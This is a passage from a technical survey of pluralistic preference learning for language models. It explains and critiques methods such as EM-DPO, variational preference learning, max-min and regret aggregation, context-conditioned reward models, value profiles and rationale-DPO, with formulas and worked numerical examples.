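With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, so its negative logarithm is the DPO loss. With three or more, it is the first step of the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a full ranking as choosing the favorite of all the responses, then the favorite of the rest, and so on. Suppose $e^{\hat r}$ is 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. The ranking A, B, C then has a probability of $\tfrac47 \times \tfrac23$, or 38%. Splitting the ranking into three pairs, as InstructGPT did, gives 36%, because it counts A over C as a separate choice even though it follows from the other two. EM-DPO uses only the annotator's favorite, so it keeps only the first factor.

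Each round begins with a soft assignment. For annotator $i$, the algorithm multiplies the probabilities that type $k$ gives to all of that person's choices $c_{ij}$, and applies Bayes' rule:

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(c_{ij})}{\sum_{l} \eta_l \prod_j P_l(c_{ij})}.$$

Suppose there are two types of annotator, currently assumed equally common. The first type's policy predicts that its annotators pick the shorter of two answers 75% of the time, and the second type's policy predicts 25%. An annotator picks the shorter answer in three pairs out of four. These choices have probability $0.75^3 \times 0.25 = 0.105$ under the first type and $0.25^3 \times 0.75 = 0.012$ under the second. The ratio is 9 to 1, so the annotator is assigned a weight of 0.9 for the first type and 0.1 for the second.

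The second half of the round updates the shares and the policies. The new $\eta_k$ is the average of $\gamma_{ik}$ over annotators. If three people answered as above and a fourth picked the longer answer three times out of four, the first type's share rises from 0.5 to $(3 \times 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.7$. Each policy then trains on everyone's choices, weighted by how likely each person is to belong to its type:

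$$\mathcal{L}_k = -\sum_i \gamma_{ik} \sum_j \log P_k(c_{ij}).$$

All four of the first annotator's choices therefore count 0.9 toward the first policy and 0.1 toward the second. The experiments use five such rounds.

If all $K$ policies began as copies of the reference model, every annotator would fit every type equally well, so all the weights would be equal and the policies would never separate. Chidambaram and colleagues instead start from groups found by K-means clustering, and acknowledge that the result is sensitive to this choice.

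### Four countries and three personalities

The first experiment uses GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of poll results by country. The researchers simulated 1,500 people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan and gave each of them 32 questions. In the poll, 84% of Mexicans supported using the army against drug traffickers, so a simulated Mexican answers "support" with a probability of 84%. The simulated person's answer becomes the preferred response, and a randomly chosen other option becomes the rejected one.

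With four policies, EM-DPO correctly predicted an average of 73.5% of choices across the four countries, compared with 73.0% for plain DPO, which did better in Indonesia and Mexico. There was little to gain, because separate policies trained with each person's country known reached only 74.0%. EM-DPO increased the average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers more, from 1.03 to 1.38, which exceeded the 1.11 of the policies that were trained with the country known. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO found hidden structure within countries. But the simulation draws everyone's answers from the national poll, so people from the same country don't differ in any lasting way, and more extreme policies are a more likely explanation.

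The second experiment tests whether choices among three options help in practice, as the identifiability theorem for three options predicts. Each simulated person has one of three personalities and makes a single choice between phrases such as "act wild and crazy". The first two personalities are exact opposites and each cover 30% of people, while the third covers the remaining 40%. The table shows the accuracy for each.

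| Method | First | Its opposite | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| K-means, then DPO, pairs | 54.4% | 54.7% | 58.4% |
| K-means, then DPO, choices among three | 56.0% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
| EM-DPO, pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| One DPO policy per known personality | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Choices among three options helped EM-DPO with the two opposed personalities but not with the third, for which plain DPO did best. This makes sense because opposite preferences cancel out in the pooled data, leaving mainly the third personality's preferences to learn. When the columns are weighted by population, the average is 58.0% for plain DPO, 60.4% for EM-DPO with three options, and 74.4% when the personalities are known, so EM-DPO closed about a seventh of the gap.

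Some of that gain may come from the extra information in a three-way choice rather than from identifiability, since the favorite beats two alternatives instead of one. K-means with DPO also improved for all three personalities, by 0.7 to 1.6 points, although it forms its groups without using the choice formula.

These accuracies also depend on how the researchers matched groups to policies. For each group, they scored the policy with the largest average reward gap on that group's own test data. A developer deploying these policies would have to infer a new user's type from a few labels, and each person in the personality experiment gave only one.

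### Inferring the user instead of the type

Keeping a separate policy for each type of annotator multiplies the storage and training compute needed. *Mixture of Experts-Direct Preference Optimization* (Bohne, Polak and colleagues) combines several experts in one model and weights their DPO losses by the prompt. This suits types of annotators who ask about different things. But two people who ask the same question get the same mixture of experts unless the prompt also describes them.

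Variational preference learning drops the fixed list of types. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train an encoder that reads a few labelled pairs from one user and outputs a normal distribution $q$ over a vector $z$, which stands for that user's tastes. The reward model takes $z$ as an extra input. Training maximises

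$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z) - r(x,y_l,z)\big)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, p\big),$$

where $p$ is a standard normal distribution. The first term rewards a $z$ that helps predict the user's choices, and the second penalises the encoder for moving away from $p$.

The first results came from data with two simulated types of user, one following GPT-4's scores for helpfulness and the other its scores for honesty. A Llama-2 reward model with the user vector predicted preferences correctly 76.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for an ordinary reward model. Poddar and colleagues had removed the pairs on which the users agreed, so no single reward could do much better than chance. With four types of user and a GPT-2 model, the gain fell to 8 percentage points.

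Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, repeated the test with newer Llama models and found almost no gain. With four types, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 57.03% with the user vector and 57.07% without it. The encoder had undergone posterior collapse, meaning it had learned to output the same distribution for everyone. This reduces the KL penalty to zero and leaves an ordinary reward model.

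Kim and Kim's remedy creates an imaginary opposite of each user by swapping the winner and loser in all of that user's pairs. An extra loss pushes the average $z$ for the opposite toward the negative of the user's own, so the encoder's output has to depend on the labels. Along with two changes to the architecture, this raised accuracy to 61.56% with four types. With two types, accuracy rose only from 62.37% to 63.28%. The original encoder hadn't collapsed in that case at the same penalty setting, but it beat the ordinary reward model by only 0.12 points, so a vector can evidently vary between users without capturing much about their preferences.

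### An ensemble that matches the votes

Both methods need several labels known to come from one person, so a developer who doesn't know who gave each label can't use either as intended. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) look for any weighted set of reward functions that reproduces the vote shares, without trying to recover the real types. Under their criterion, called pairwise calibration, if 75% of annotators prefer A to B, reward functions with 75% of the total weight should score A higher.

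They prove that a set of reward models of size proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ can bring the average squared error below $\varepsilon$, so a small set can be enough. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even when the true votes are known. Their practical method therefore adds one reward model at a time. The first model learns the vote shares, and each later one learns the remaining error. The method recalculates the weights after each addition.

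The developer can train a policy on each reward function and then show users several answers, let users choose a policy, or sample a policy according to its weight. With sampling, a minority preference shapes some of the answers, but the people who hold that preference won't necessarily receive them.

This is one of the few methods in this area tested on real human votes, in MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and a set of Reddit summaries. (A fourth dataset uses model-based scores.) On held-out prompts, ensembles of two to four models had a lower error than any single reward function that always picks one response in each pair. This is a weak test, though. Some algebra shows that predicting an even vote on every pair also gives a lower error whenever the average majority is below 75%. The average majority was 63% on MultiPref and 74% on HelpSteer2, so two completely opposed reward functions with equal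 weight would pass the test on both. The Reddit result is better evidence because the average majority there was 84%. Halpern and colleagues also don't compare the ensemble with a single reward model that predicts vote shares through the logistic function.

Pairwise calibration treats every annotator as perfectly consistent, so if everyone wavers evenly between A and B, the ensemble represents them as two camps. Halpern and colleagues also note that the ensemble learns only from pairs, so it may misrepresent how many people would pick each response from a larger set.

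### Why preference data favor a weighted average

Developers often want one policy for everyone, perhaps because the model won't know who is asking. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions as implicit rules for aggregating preferences. Once each type of annotator has a separate reward, the developer has to choose the rule explicitly.

Shirali and colleagues study rules that compute a response's overall score from each annotator type's reward for it. They prove that, under mild conditions, such a rule can rank the responses in the same order for every set of rewards that fits the preference data only if it is affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. This excludes max-min, which maximises the reward of the worst-off type, and Nash social welfare, which multiplies the types' rewards.

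Adding a constant to all of one annotator type's rewards does not change that type's choices. It shifts a weighted sum of the types' rewards equally for every response, so the ranking by that sum stays the same. But the constant can change which type counts as worst off.

The earlier example with three summary lengths shows the effect. Without the KL penalty, the max-min policy always writes medium summaries, which give every type of reader a reward of 1. Adding 2 to all the rewards of the readers who slightly favor medium fits the same votes, but the max-min policy then writes short summaries half the time and long ones the other half. In both cases, the average reward is higher for short and long summaries than for medium ones.

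The theorem doesn't imply that the types should have equal weight. Shirali and colleagues argue for the plain average on moral grounds, because unequal weights would need a strong justification. The average is also hard to find, since anonymous votes don't determine it. A developer who prefers max-min could reply that the theorem only shows that comparisons are the wrong data. Ratings against a fixed standard, such as "good enough to use", could supply the missing zero point if people understood the standard the same way.

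### The case for protecting the worst-off group

An average can also harm a small group for a modest gain to a large one. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows how quickly an ordinary reward model stops reflecting a minority's preferences as the minority gets smaller. The experiment used GPT-4 to simulate annotators with two different sets of preferences and varied the size of the groups.

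| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage happens by the time the majority is twice the size of the minority. When the majority is ten times the size, the model ranks responses in the wrong order for the minority more than half the time.

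MaxMin-RLHF learns a reward model for each type of annotator with a cruder version of the EM procedure, which assigns each annotator entirely to the best-fitting type. The annotator with a weight of 0.9 in the earlier example would count fully toward the first type. In each round of reinforcement learning, the algorithm finds the type with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy to raise that reward.

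Across three pairs of groups, the resulting policy beat the untrained model in 54.5% to 57.8% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 55.6% to 60.0% by the second's. Policies trained on ten-to-one data won only 45% to 46% by the minority's standards. But the group reward models came from evenly mixed annotators, so a single reward model trained on equal groups is a fairer baseline. The advantage over that baseline ranged from 0.8 to 8 points, on only 50 prompts.

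Both groups gained, so their preferences can't have been in direct conflict. There is no direct conflict in the paper's smaller experiment either, where 80% of annotators want positive film reviews and 20% want short ones, since a review can be both. But when every gain for one group is a loss for another, max-min will impose a large loss on the majority if that prevents a slightly larger loss to the minority.

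Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the worst-case idea directly to DPO. (They abbreviate the method to GRPO, like an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm.) The objective is

$$\min_\pi \max_g \; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi, \mathcal{D}_g),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_g$ contains the comparisons from group $g$. The algorithm gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and trains on the weighted sum. The developer has to know the groups in advance, and the prompt states the group, so the policy can still answer each one differently.

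Constants added to a group's rewards don't affect the DPO loss, but a high loss doesn't always mean that the policy serves a group badly. A group that splits evenly on every pair has a loss of at least 0.69 under any policy, while a group that splits nine to one can reach 0.33. If these are the only two groups, the algorithm may put most of its weight on the evenly split one, even when that group's loss is already at its minimum.

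Ramesh and colleagues tested a version with a squared loss on poll data from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It achieved better accuracy and loss than the ordinary method for the worst-served country. They always used a country's most popular answer as the preferred one, so the training data left out minority preferences within each country. They acknowledge that the worst-case objective may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they offer a variant that trades off worst-case and average performance.

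### Minimising the largest regret

Chidambaram and colleagues combine their types by regret. A type's regret is the reward it loses when everyone gets the shared policy $\pi$ instead of that type's own policy $\pi_k$:

$$R_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_k}\big[\hat r_k(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r_k(x,y)\big].$$

This rule minimizes the largest regret while keeping the model close to the reference model. Regret is a difference between rewards, so a constant added to all of a type's rewards cancels out, which avoids the main problem with max-min. In the summary-length example, the trained model writes short and long summaries half the time each, regardless of the choice of zero point.

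The theorem does not apply to min-max regret, because regret judges a response partly by what other responses the type could have had. Shirali and colleagues point out that Borda count avoids the theorem in a similar way, and that this causes its problems. Min-max regret can also change its choices when a new alternative is added. Suppose a fourth kind of summary becomes available, which the readers who slightly favor medium summaries value at 5 and the other two types of reader value at −10. The min-max policy would use the new kind only 7% of the time, but it would write medium summaries the other 93%, having never written them before.

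To train the shared policy, the researchers give each type a weight and run weighted DPO for a few batches. They then compute each type's regret and increase the weights of the types with the highest regret. The table compares the shared policy's largest regret with that of plain DPO and that of sampling equally from the separate policies.

| Method | Opinion surveys | Personalities |
|---|---|---|
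| Min-max regret | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| Plain DPO | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Uniform sampling | 3.54 | 6.26 |

Compared with plain DPO, the rule cut the largest regret by 46% on the surveys but only 17% on the personalities. Uniform sampling did worst on both, so giving every type an equal turn isn't necessarily fair in this sense.

This test computes rewards from EM-DPO's own policies. In the personality data, EM-DPO fitted four types to three personalities and predicted those personalities' preferences with only about 60% accuracy. Lower regret shows that the optimisation works, but if the inferred types are wrong, the people they represent may be no better off.

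The rules also treat inconsistent annotators in opposite ways. Annotators who answer erratically have small reward gaps, so a type made up of them has low regret and gets little weight under the regret rule. The worst-loss rule gives that type more weight. Neither weight reflects how much these annotators care about the answer.

The right rule depends partly on why the developer asked annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that papers give annotators different normative roles, often implicitly. In some cases, annotators extend the designers' own preferences to new examples. A group that disagrees then has no special claim to protection and may have misunderstood the instructions. Max-min and regret make more sense if annotators represent people who are entitled to a say.

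### Discrete types, few labels and simulated people

Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences probably lie on a continuum. They tune the number of types, $K$, and four types gave the best results on both datasets, including the one with three personalities. The inferred types are therefore best understood as a convenient summary. A different $K$ would produce different groups, which matters to a developer who wants to protect "the worst-off group".

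Assigning people to types also takes more labels when the types are similar. If one type picks the shorter answer 75% of the time and the other 25%, five or six labels are typically enough to reach a weight of 0.95 on the correct type. At 55% and 45%, it takes about 150. MultiPref has roughly 200 labels per annotator, enough to test this on real people, but few chatbot users would answer 150 questions before getting a personalised reply.

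The strongest results for learned types still come from simulated people. Poddar and colleagues, Kim and Kim, and Bohne and colleagues all build users from GPT-4's judgements on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and Chakraborty and colleagues use GPT-4 as the annotators. The opinion surveys record real answers, but only as national percentages. Simulated users of the same type differ only by chance, as EM-DPO assumes, whereas a real person's answers are also linked by habits and tastes that no small set of types captures. The coffee test by Brodkey and colleagues used real people's ratings, but with groups chosen in advance.

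A more convincing test would fit the types to some of each MultiPref annotator's votes and predict the rest. The baselines should include plain DPO and a model that uses only how often each person prefers the longer answer, since verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in that dataset.

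## Criteria and context as inputs to a preference model

Sorting annotators into types assumes that each person's taste is fixed, but it can depend on context. A physicist might want a technical answer to "Why is the sky blue?" when preparing a lecture and a simple one when a child has asked. These two verdicts would contradict each other in a dataset that held only prompts and responses, but not in one that also recorded who each answer was for.

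Context here means information fixed before the judgement, such as the user's goal, the criterion to apply or a description of the annotator. If $z$ stands for the context, the overall vote is an average over contexts:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\; P(A \succ B \mid x, z),$$

where $p(z \mid x)$ is how often context $z$ lies behind prompt $x$.

Suppose A is a technical answer and B a simple one. Experts prefer A 90% of the time and beginners 10% of the time. With equal numbers of each, the overall preference rate for A is $\tfrac12(0.9) + \tfrac12(0.1) = 0.5$, so DPO fits a reward gap of zero. A model that takes the annotator's expertise as input can instead fit a gap of 2.20 for experts and −2.20 for beginners. Two random annotators disagree half the time, but two from the same group disagree only 18% of the time, so context explains most of the disagreement.

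The overall vote also depends on which annotators the developer recruits. With four beginners for every expert, A's share falls to 26%, even though the preferences within each group stay the same.

### Context first, then preference

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, split the prediction into two steps. The model first settles on a context, which someone specifies or the model infers, and then judges the responses in that context. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true reward gap in the true context $c$, let $\hat\Delta_c$ be the model's estimate of it, and let $\hat c$ be the context that the model assumes. Then

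$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|.$$

The first term is the error the model would make even with the correct context. The second is the change in its estimate from using the wrong context. Suppose a beginner asks, so the true gap is −2.20. The model would estimate −1.50 for a beginner, but it misclassifies the user as an expert and estimates 2.00. Of its total error of 4.20, 0.70 comes from scoring the responses and 3.50 from misclassifying the user.

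This is just the triangle inequality, so it holds for any choice of contexts, including useless ones. If the context is "the preferred response is A", the first term vanishes, but working out the context is then as hard as answering the original question. A context is more useful if it applies to many comparisons.

When several contexts are possible, Pitis and colleagues define the overall reward as the average reward across those contexts. Ordinary reward models instead average the votes, which leads them to rank by Borda count.

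### Data in which the preference reverses

To test whether models use context, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write two criteria and two responses for each prompt, with each response better under a different criterion. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one criterion is the use of nutritional and historical facts, and the other is a focus on the economic impact on the food industry. A second version of the data replaces each criterion with a scenario that implies it, such as a student writing for a nutrition class. After filtering, 10,167 prompts remained for training and 1,000 for testing. The researchers judged 100 examples from each version without seeing the labels, and their judgments matched the labels on 97% of the criteria examples and 95% of the scenario examples.

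A model that ignores the context gets 50% on this test, because every preference reverses in the other context.

| Model | Accuracy with a criterion | Accuracy with a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model, 7 billion parameters | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70 billion parameters | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| The Mistral model after training on such data | 98.5% | 96.2% |

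The result in the last row is overly favorable because the training and test examples come from the same generator. On Multifaceted Bench, which other researchers built from system prompts, training raised the Mistral model's accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7%.

Models can also ignore a context that conflicts with their usual judgement. In one test, the context was a request for bad examples, with an instruction to rate poor answers highly. On pairs from Chatbot Arena, a model that followed this instruction would rarely pick the response that the human voter had preferred. The original Mistral model still picked it 64.8% of the time, the retrained one 51.8% and GPT-4 Turbo 39.3%.

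A single description of a user can help a model predict that user's preferences on many prompts. Pitis and colleagues wrote profiles of five imaginary users and had GPT-4 Turbo label the test set as each user would. The retrained model correctly predicted 52.8% of these labels without a profile and 80.3% with the right one. When GPT-4 Turbo inferred the profile from a user's choices, accuracy was 63.7% with two choices and 76.2% with 32. Real people's choices probably match their descriptions less closely than GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the profiles.

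### Value profiles

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, tried something similar with real raters. One language model reads some of a person's past ratings and lists values that might explain them, such as a high tolerance for offensive language. A second model, trained on data from a separate set of people, uses this list to predict the person's other ratings.

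The profiles reportedly preserve over 70% of the usable information in the ratings they summarise, but those ratings remove only a small part of the uncertainty about a person's next rating. The table shows how much each kind of information lowers the test loss compared with a model given no information about the rater.

| Task | Demographics | Value profile | 8 to 32 of the person's own ratings |
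|---|---|---|---|
| Political opinions | 13% | 12% | 16% |
| Hate speech | 0.5% | 11% | 14% |
| Toxicity in chatbot conversations | 0.3% | 11% | 16% |
| Preferred chatbot responses (PRISM) | 0.7% | 3% | 1% |

Profiles therefore beat demographics except on political opinions, which party and ideology predict well. But profiles removed only about a tenth of the uncertainty on the three larger datasets. On PRISM, the only one of these tasks about choosing between responses, they lowered the loss by 3%. Sorensen and colleagues caution that results on this small dataset are noisier, which may be why the profiles seem to outperform the ratings they came from. On another dataset, ValuePrism, profiles lowered the loss by 34%, but each "rater" there is a single value, right or duty, which is much easier to describe than a person.

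The information in a profile may also be of little use for ranking responses. On the toxicity data, sorting people into two profiles kept 60% of the information in their own ratings, but the profiles differ mainly in how readily a person calls something toxic. A strict rater and a lenient one may still agree about which of two answers is worse.

A written profile has one advantage over a numerical user vector because the user can read and correct it. Given two profiles and two sets of predictions, Gemini matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time, so the predictions mostly follow sensibly from the text. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) infers a new person's reward function directly from a few example choices, without a written description.

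### A label for each criterion

Criteria are a more structured kind of context. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), each comparison has a separate label for each criterion, so A can win on precision and B on clarity without contradiction.

How much these labels add depends on how often they differ. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, measured this in HelpSteer, where people scored responses on five qualities. Among pairs with labels for both qualities, the helpfulness and correctness labels favored different responses in only 3%, helpfulness and coherence in 7%, and helpfulness and brevity in 77%. A separate label for length can therefore add much more than one for correctness.

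### λ-DPO

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, combine several criteria in one loss, called λ-DPO. Suppose a prompt has $N$ responses and $m$ criteria. Each criterion $k$ supplies a target distribution $p_k$ over the responses and has a weight $\lambda_k$, and the weights sum to one. With $\hat r$ for the implied reward, the loss is

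$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} p^{\lambda}(y_i \mid x)\,\log \frac{e^{\hat r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j} e^{\hat r(x,y_j)}}\right], \qquad p^{\lambda} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \lambda_k\, p_k.$$

With two responses, this is DPO with a soft label. The target has the same form as the average over contexts, with $\lambda_k$ in place of $p(z \mid x)$. If A is preferred with 90% probability on precision and B is preferred with 90% probability on clarity, equal weights give a target of 50/50.

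The weights $\lambda$ can vary at random during training. Sun and colleagues say that changing $\lambda$ later lets a user adjust the model's priorities without retraining, but the published loss doesn't make this possible because the weights appear only in the target and never in the input to the policy. The loss is also linear in the weights, so averaging over uniformly random weights gives exactly the same loss as fixing every weight at $1/m$, and the policy learns that equal-weight compromise. The paper doesn't test changing $\lambda$ after training.

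*AMoPO* (2025) avoids this problem by writing the criteria and the response's scores into the prompt, so the policy can learn to answer differently for different criteria.

The λ-DPO experiments used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored the responses. The table shows average accuracy on six standard benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA.

| Model | SimPO | DPO | λ-DPO, equal weights |
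|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 43.65% | 43.69% | 46.23% |
| Qwen, 1.8B | 36.83% | 36.84% | 39.95% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 59.23% | 58.44% | 63.26% |
| Qwen2, 7B | 60.29% | 60.52% | 61.49% |

Training on a single criterion produces most of the gain. The smallest Llama model reached between 45.53% and 45.78% this way, depending on the criterion. That is about three quarters of the improvement from DPO to λ-DPO, possibly because the loss uses the whole list of responses. A scheduler that favors weights with high predicted benchmark accuracy raised the average to 46.82%. By the same linearity, the scheduler is equivalent to another fixed mixture, apart from sampling noise. For the ten weightings listed in the paper, that mixture gives the four criteria weights of about 20%, 23%, 32% and 25%.

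The benchmarks have correct answers, so they can't show whether λ-DPO serves people who disagree.

### A separate model for each weighting

Multi-Objective DPO (MODPO) does let the developer choose a trade-off, but as *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) points out, each weighting needs its own policy. For two criteria, MODPO trains on comparisons by the first and takes scores for the second from a reward model. With a weight of $w$ on the first criterion, its loss is

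$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{u-(1-w)\,m}{w}\right),$$

where $u$ is the policy's implied reward gap and $m$ is the gap by the second criterion. If A is better by 2 points on helpfulness but worse by 1 on brevity, equal weights aim for $u = 0.5(2) + 0.5(-1) = 0.5$.

Tsoi and Dönmez trained preference models on HelpSteer that take the weight between two criteria as an input. Helpfulness and correctness improved together at every weight, so there was no trade-off between them. With helpfulness and brevity, the weight worked as intended: low values favored shorter answers and high values favored more helpful ones.

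On UltraFeedback, models trained with the same method got worse on the second criterion at every weight, even though helpfulness rarely conflicted there with honesty, truthfulness or instruction-following. They had begun to write long, repetitive answers, and blocking the repetition raised the scores for both criteria. A reward model did all the scoring, so it isn't clear whether the answers improved or the reward model just gives repetitive text lower scores.

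### When fixed weights can't work

In *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue that annotators should record why they preferred a response and whether the choice depends on the context. Otherwise a model may learn that people like cautious answers without learning when caution matters.

They also prove that separate scores aren't enough if the weights ignore context. Suppose a technical answer gets 9 for precision and 4 for clarity, and a simple answer gets 5 and 9, whoever is asking. Any fixed weights then rank the two answers in the same order for experts and beginners. If experts prefer the technical answer and beginners prefer the simple one, that ranking is wrong for at least one group. Either the weights or the scores have to depend on the context.

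For some criteria, Zhou and colleagues reject weights. Summarising a document may be harmless if the user owns it but raise a privacy problem if it contains someone else's data. In their scheme, the model first rules out responses that violate an active constraint and only then compares the rest on helpfulness or style. The proposal includes no experiments, and they acknowledge that overly broad constraints would cause needless refusals.

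### Contexts invented after the choice

Almost any choice fits some criterion, so a plausible context may have had nothing to do with the annotator's decision. Pitis and colleagues tested their retrained model on 1,000 Chatbot Arena votes, and it predicted 77.2% of them without context. When GPT-4 wrote a likely criterion from the prompt and the two responses, accuracy rose only to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which response the voter had chosen, accuracy rose to 90.9%. A criterion written with knowledge of the vote can reveal the vote without having influenced it. If only the chosen response contains an example, "illustrates the point with an example" predicts the vote even if the voter never noticed the example.

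The remedy is to set the context before annotators make their judgements, or to test it on choices that were not used to write it. Value profiles passed this test on the three larger datasets, raising accuracy on unseen ratings by 4 to 8 percentage points. Reasons that annotators give after choosing need the same test.

### Disagreement within a context

People who share a context still disagree, and one person may give different answers on different days. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retested people and found that they preferred the same response as before only 68% of the time, although any description of the person or the query would have been the same both times.

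However, people within a context don't have to agree for the average over contexts to work. In the example, 90% of experts prefer A, and a soft label of 0.9 preserves that split. Sorensen and colleagues found that their predicted probabilities closely matched how often people gave each rating. But on the larger datasets, people's own ratings predicted their other ratings better than profiles did, so some of the variation that the profiles left unexplained was stable rather than random.

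### Choosing the context at deployment

When a model takes context as input, someone has to choose that context. Pooled training still involves this choice, but implicitly, because the mix of annotators determines how much weight each group's preferences get. If four in five annotators are beginners who prefer simple answers, the model learns to favor simple answers for everyone.

Guessing the context can be worse than ignoring it. Suppose four in five users are beginners. Always giving the simple answer matches the user's preference 74% of the time. If the model instead guesses each user's level and is right three times in four, its answer matches only 70% of the time. The guess has to be right more than 80% of the time to be worth using. Asking the user avoids the error but requires an extra question.

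Users can reasonably decide how technical an answer should be, but they should not control every trade-off. Tsoi and Dönmez warn that anyone who can shift the weight from harmlessness to helpfulness can also make a model less safe. They would let the people affected choose which trade-offs to offer, while Zhou and colleagues say that more work is needed on who has the authority to set objectives.

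## Annotators' stated reasons as training data

Many annotators write down why they preferred a response, but the usual losses don't use this text. Annotators give these reasons after choosing, to justify the choice, whereas context is fixed before the judgement.

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. Response A lists ten methods and response B gives one. Two annotators pick A because it is thorough, and two pick B because it is brief. Annotators choosing at random could have produced the same votes, but the stated reasons suggest two different tastes. Whether a model learns anything about those tastes depends on where the reasons enter the training objective.

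### Target, input or hidden variable

Let $v$ be the verdict on a pair and $t$ the text of the reason. (The formulas leave out the two responses, which the model also sees.) If the reason is a target, the model predicts the verdict and then the reason given for it:

$$P(v, t \mid x) = P(v \mid x)\,P(t \mid x, v).$$

If the reason is an input, someone supplies it and the model predicts only the verdict, $P(v \mid x, t)$. If it is a hidden variable, the model considers every reason an annotator might have had and adds up the results:

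$$P(v \mid x) = \sum_t P(t \mid x)\,P(v \mid x, t).$$

The table shows the best fit to the four carpet votes. One bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss.

| Use of the reason | What the model learns | Uncertainty about the verdict | Uncertainty about the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A and B each win half the time, and the winner determines the reason | 1 bit | 0 bits once the verdict is known |
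| Input | A wins if the reason is "thorough", B if it is "brief" | 0 bits once the reason is known | Not modelled |
| Hidden variable | Each reason applies half the time and determines the winner | 0 bits once the reason is known | 1 bit |

The reasons don't make the vote easier to predict from the prompt and responses alone, because the vote depends on the reason, which is still uncertain. A policy that doesn't know what the user wants should therefore still have a reward gap of zero between A and B. As with context, using the reason as an input gives a separate gap for each reason, but the policy can use these gaps only if the user says whether to be thorough or brief. If nobody recorded the reasons, the hidden-variable formula can't recover them from the votes, since many populations would produce the same even split.

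The target formula has the most natural order for reasons that people write after choosing, because it puts the choice before the reason. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) repeats the criticism that it makes little sense to generate a reason before deciding what it should explain.

### Rationale-DPO

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, use the reason as a target. They take the product $P(v \mid x)\,P(t \mid x, v)$ and replace the first factor with DPO's formula for the verdict. For the second, they ask the policy why the winner is better and use the probability that it would write the given reason. The negative logarithm of the product, with a weight $\gamma$ on the reason, is the rationale-DPO loss:

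$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l) + \gamma \log \pi_\theta(t \mid x,\, y_w \succ y_l)\big].$$

With $\gamma = 1$ this is the exact likelihood of the verdict and the reason together. The main experiments use $\gamma = 2$.

The preference term doesn't include the annotators' reasons, so for the carpet votes it is lowest at a gap of zero whatever they wrote. Learning to write "it is brief" may also change how the model answers, but only because the same network weights produce both the reasons and the responses.

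That indirect effect can be large, and bad reasons can evidently ruin a model's responses even when the verdicts are right. When Just and colleagues shuffled the reasons between examples but kept every verdict, the resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons with a model trained on the correct reasons. A model trained on reasons with their meaning reversed won 10%.

The experiments used up to 12,000 pairs from each of two public datasets, Orca DPO Pairs and UltraFeedback. A language model wrote one reason for each recorded verdict. In the main runs, this was the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that was then trained. With GPT-4o as judge, DPO on Orca levelled off at a win rate of about 60% against the supervised model after 9,000 pairs, while rationale-DPO reached that rate with 3,000. With equal amounts of data, adding the reasons raised the win rate by 8 to 9%. In direct comparisons,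 rationale-DPO beat DPO more than 60% of the time on both datasets.

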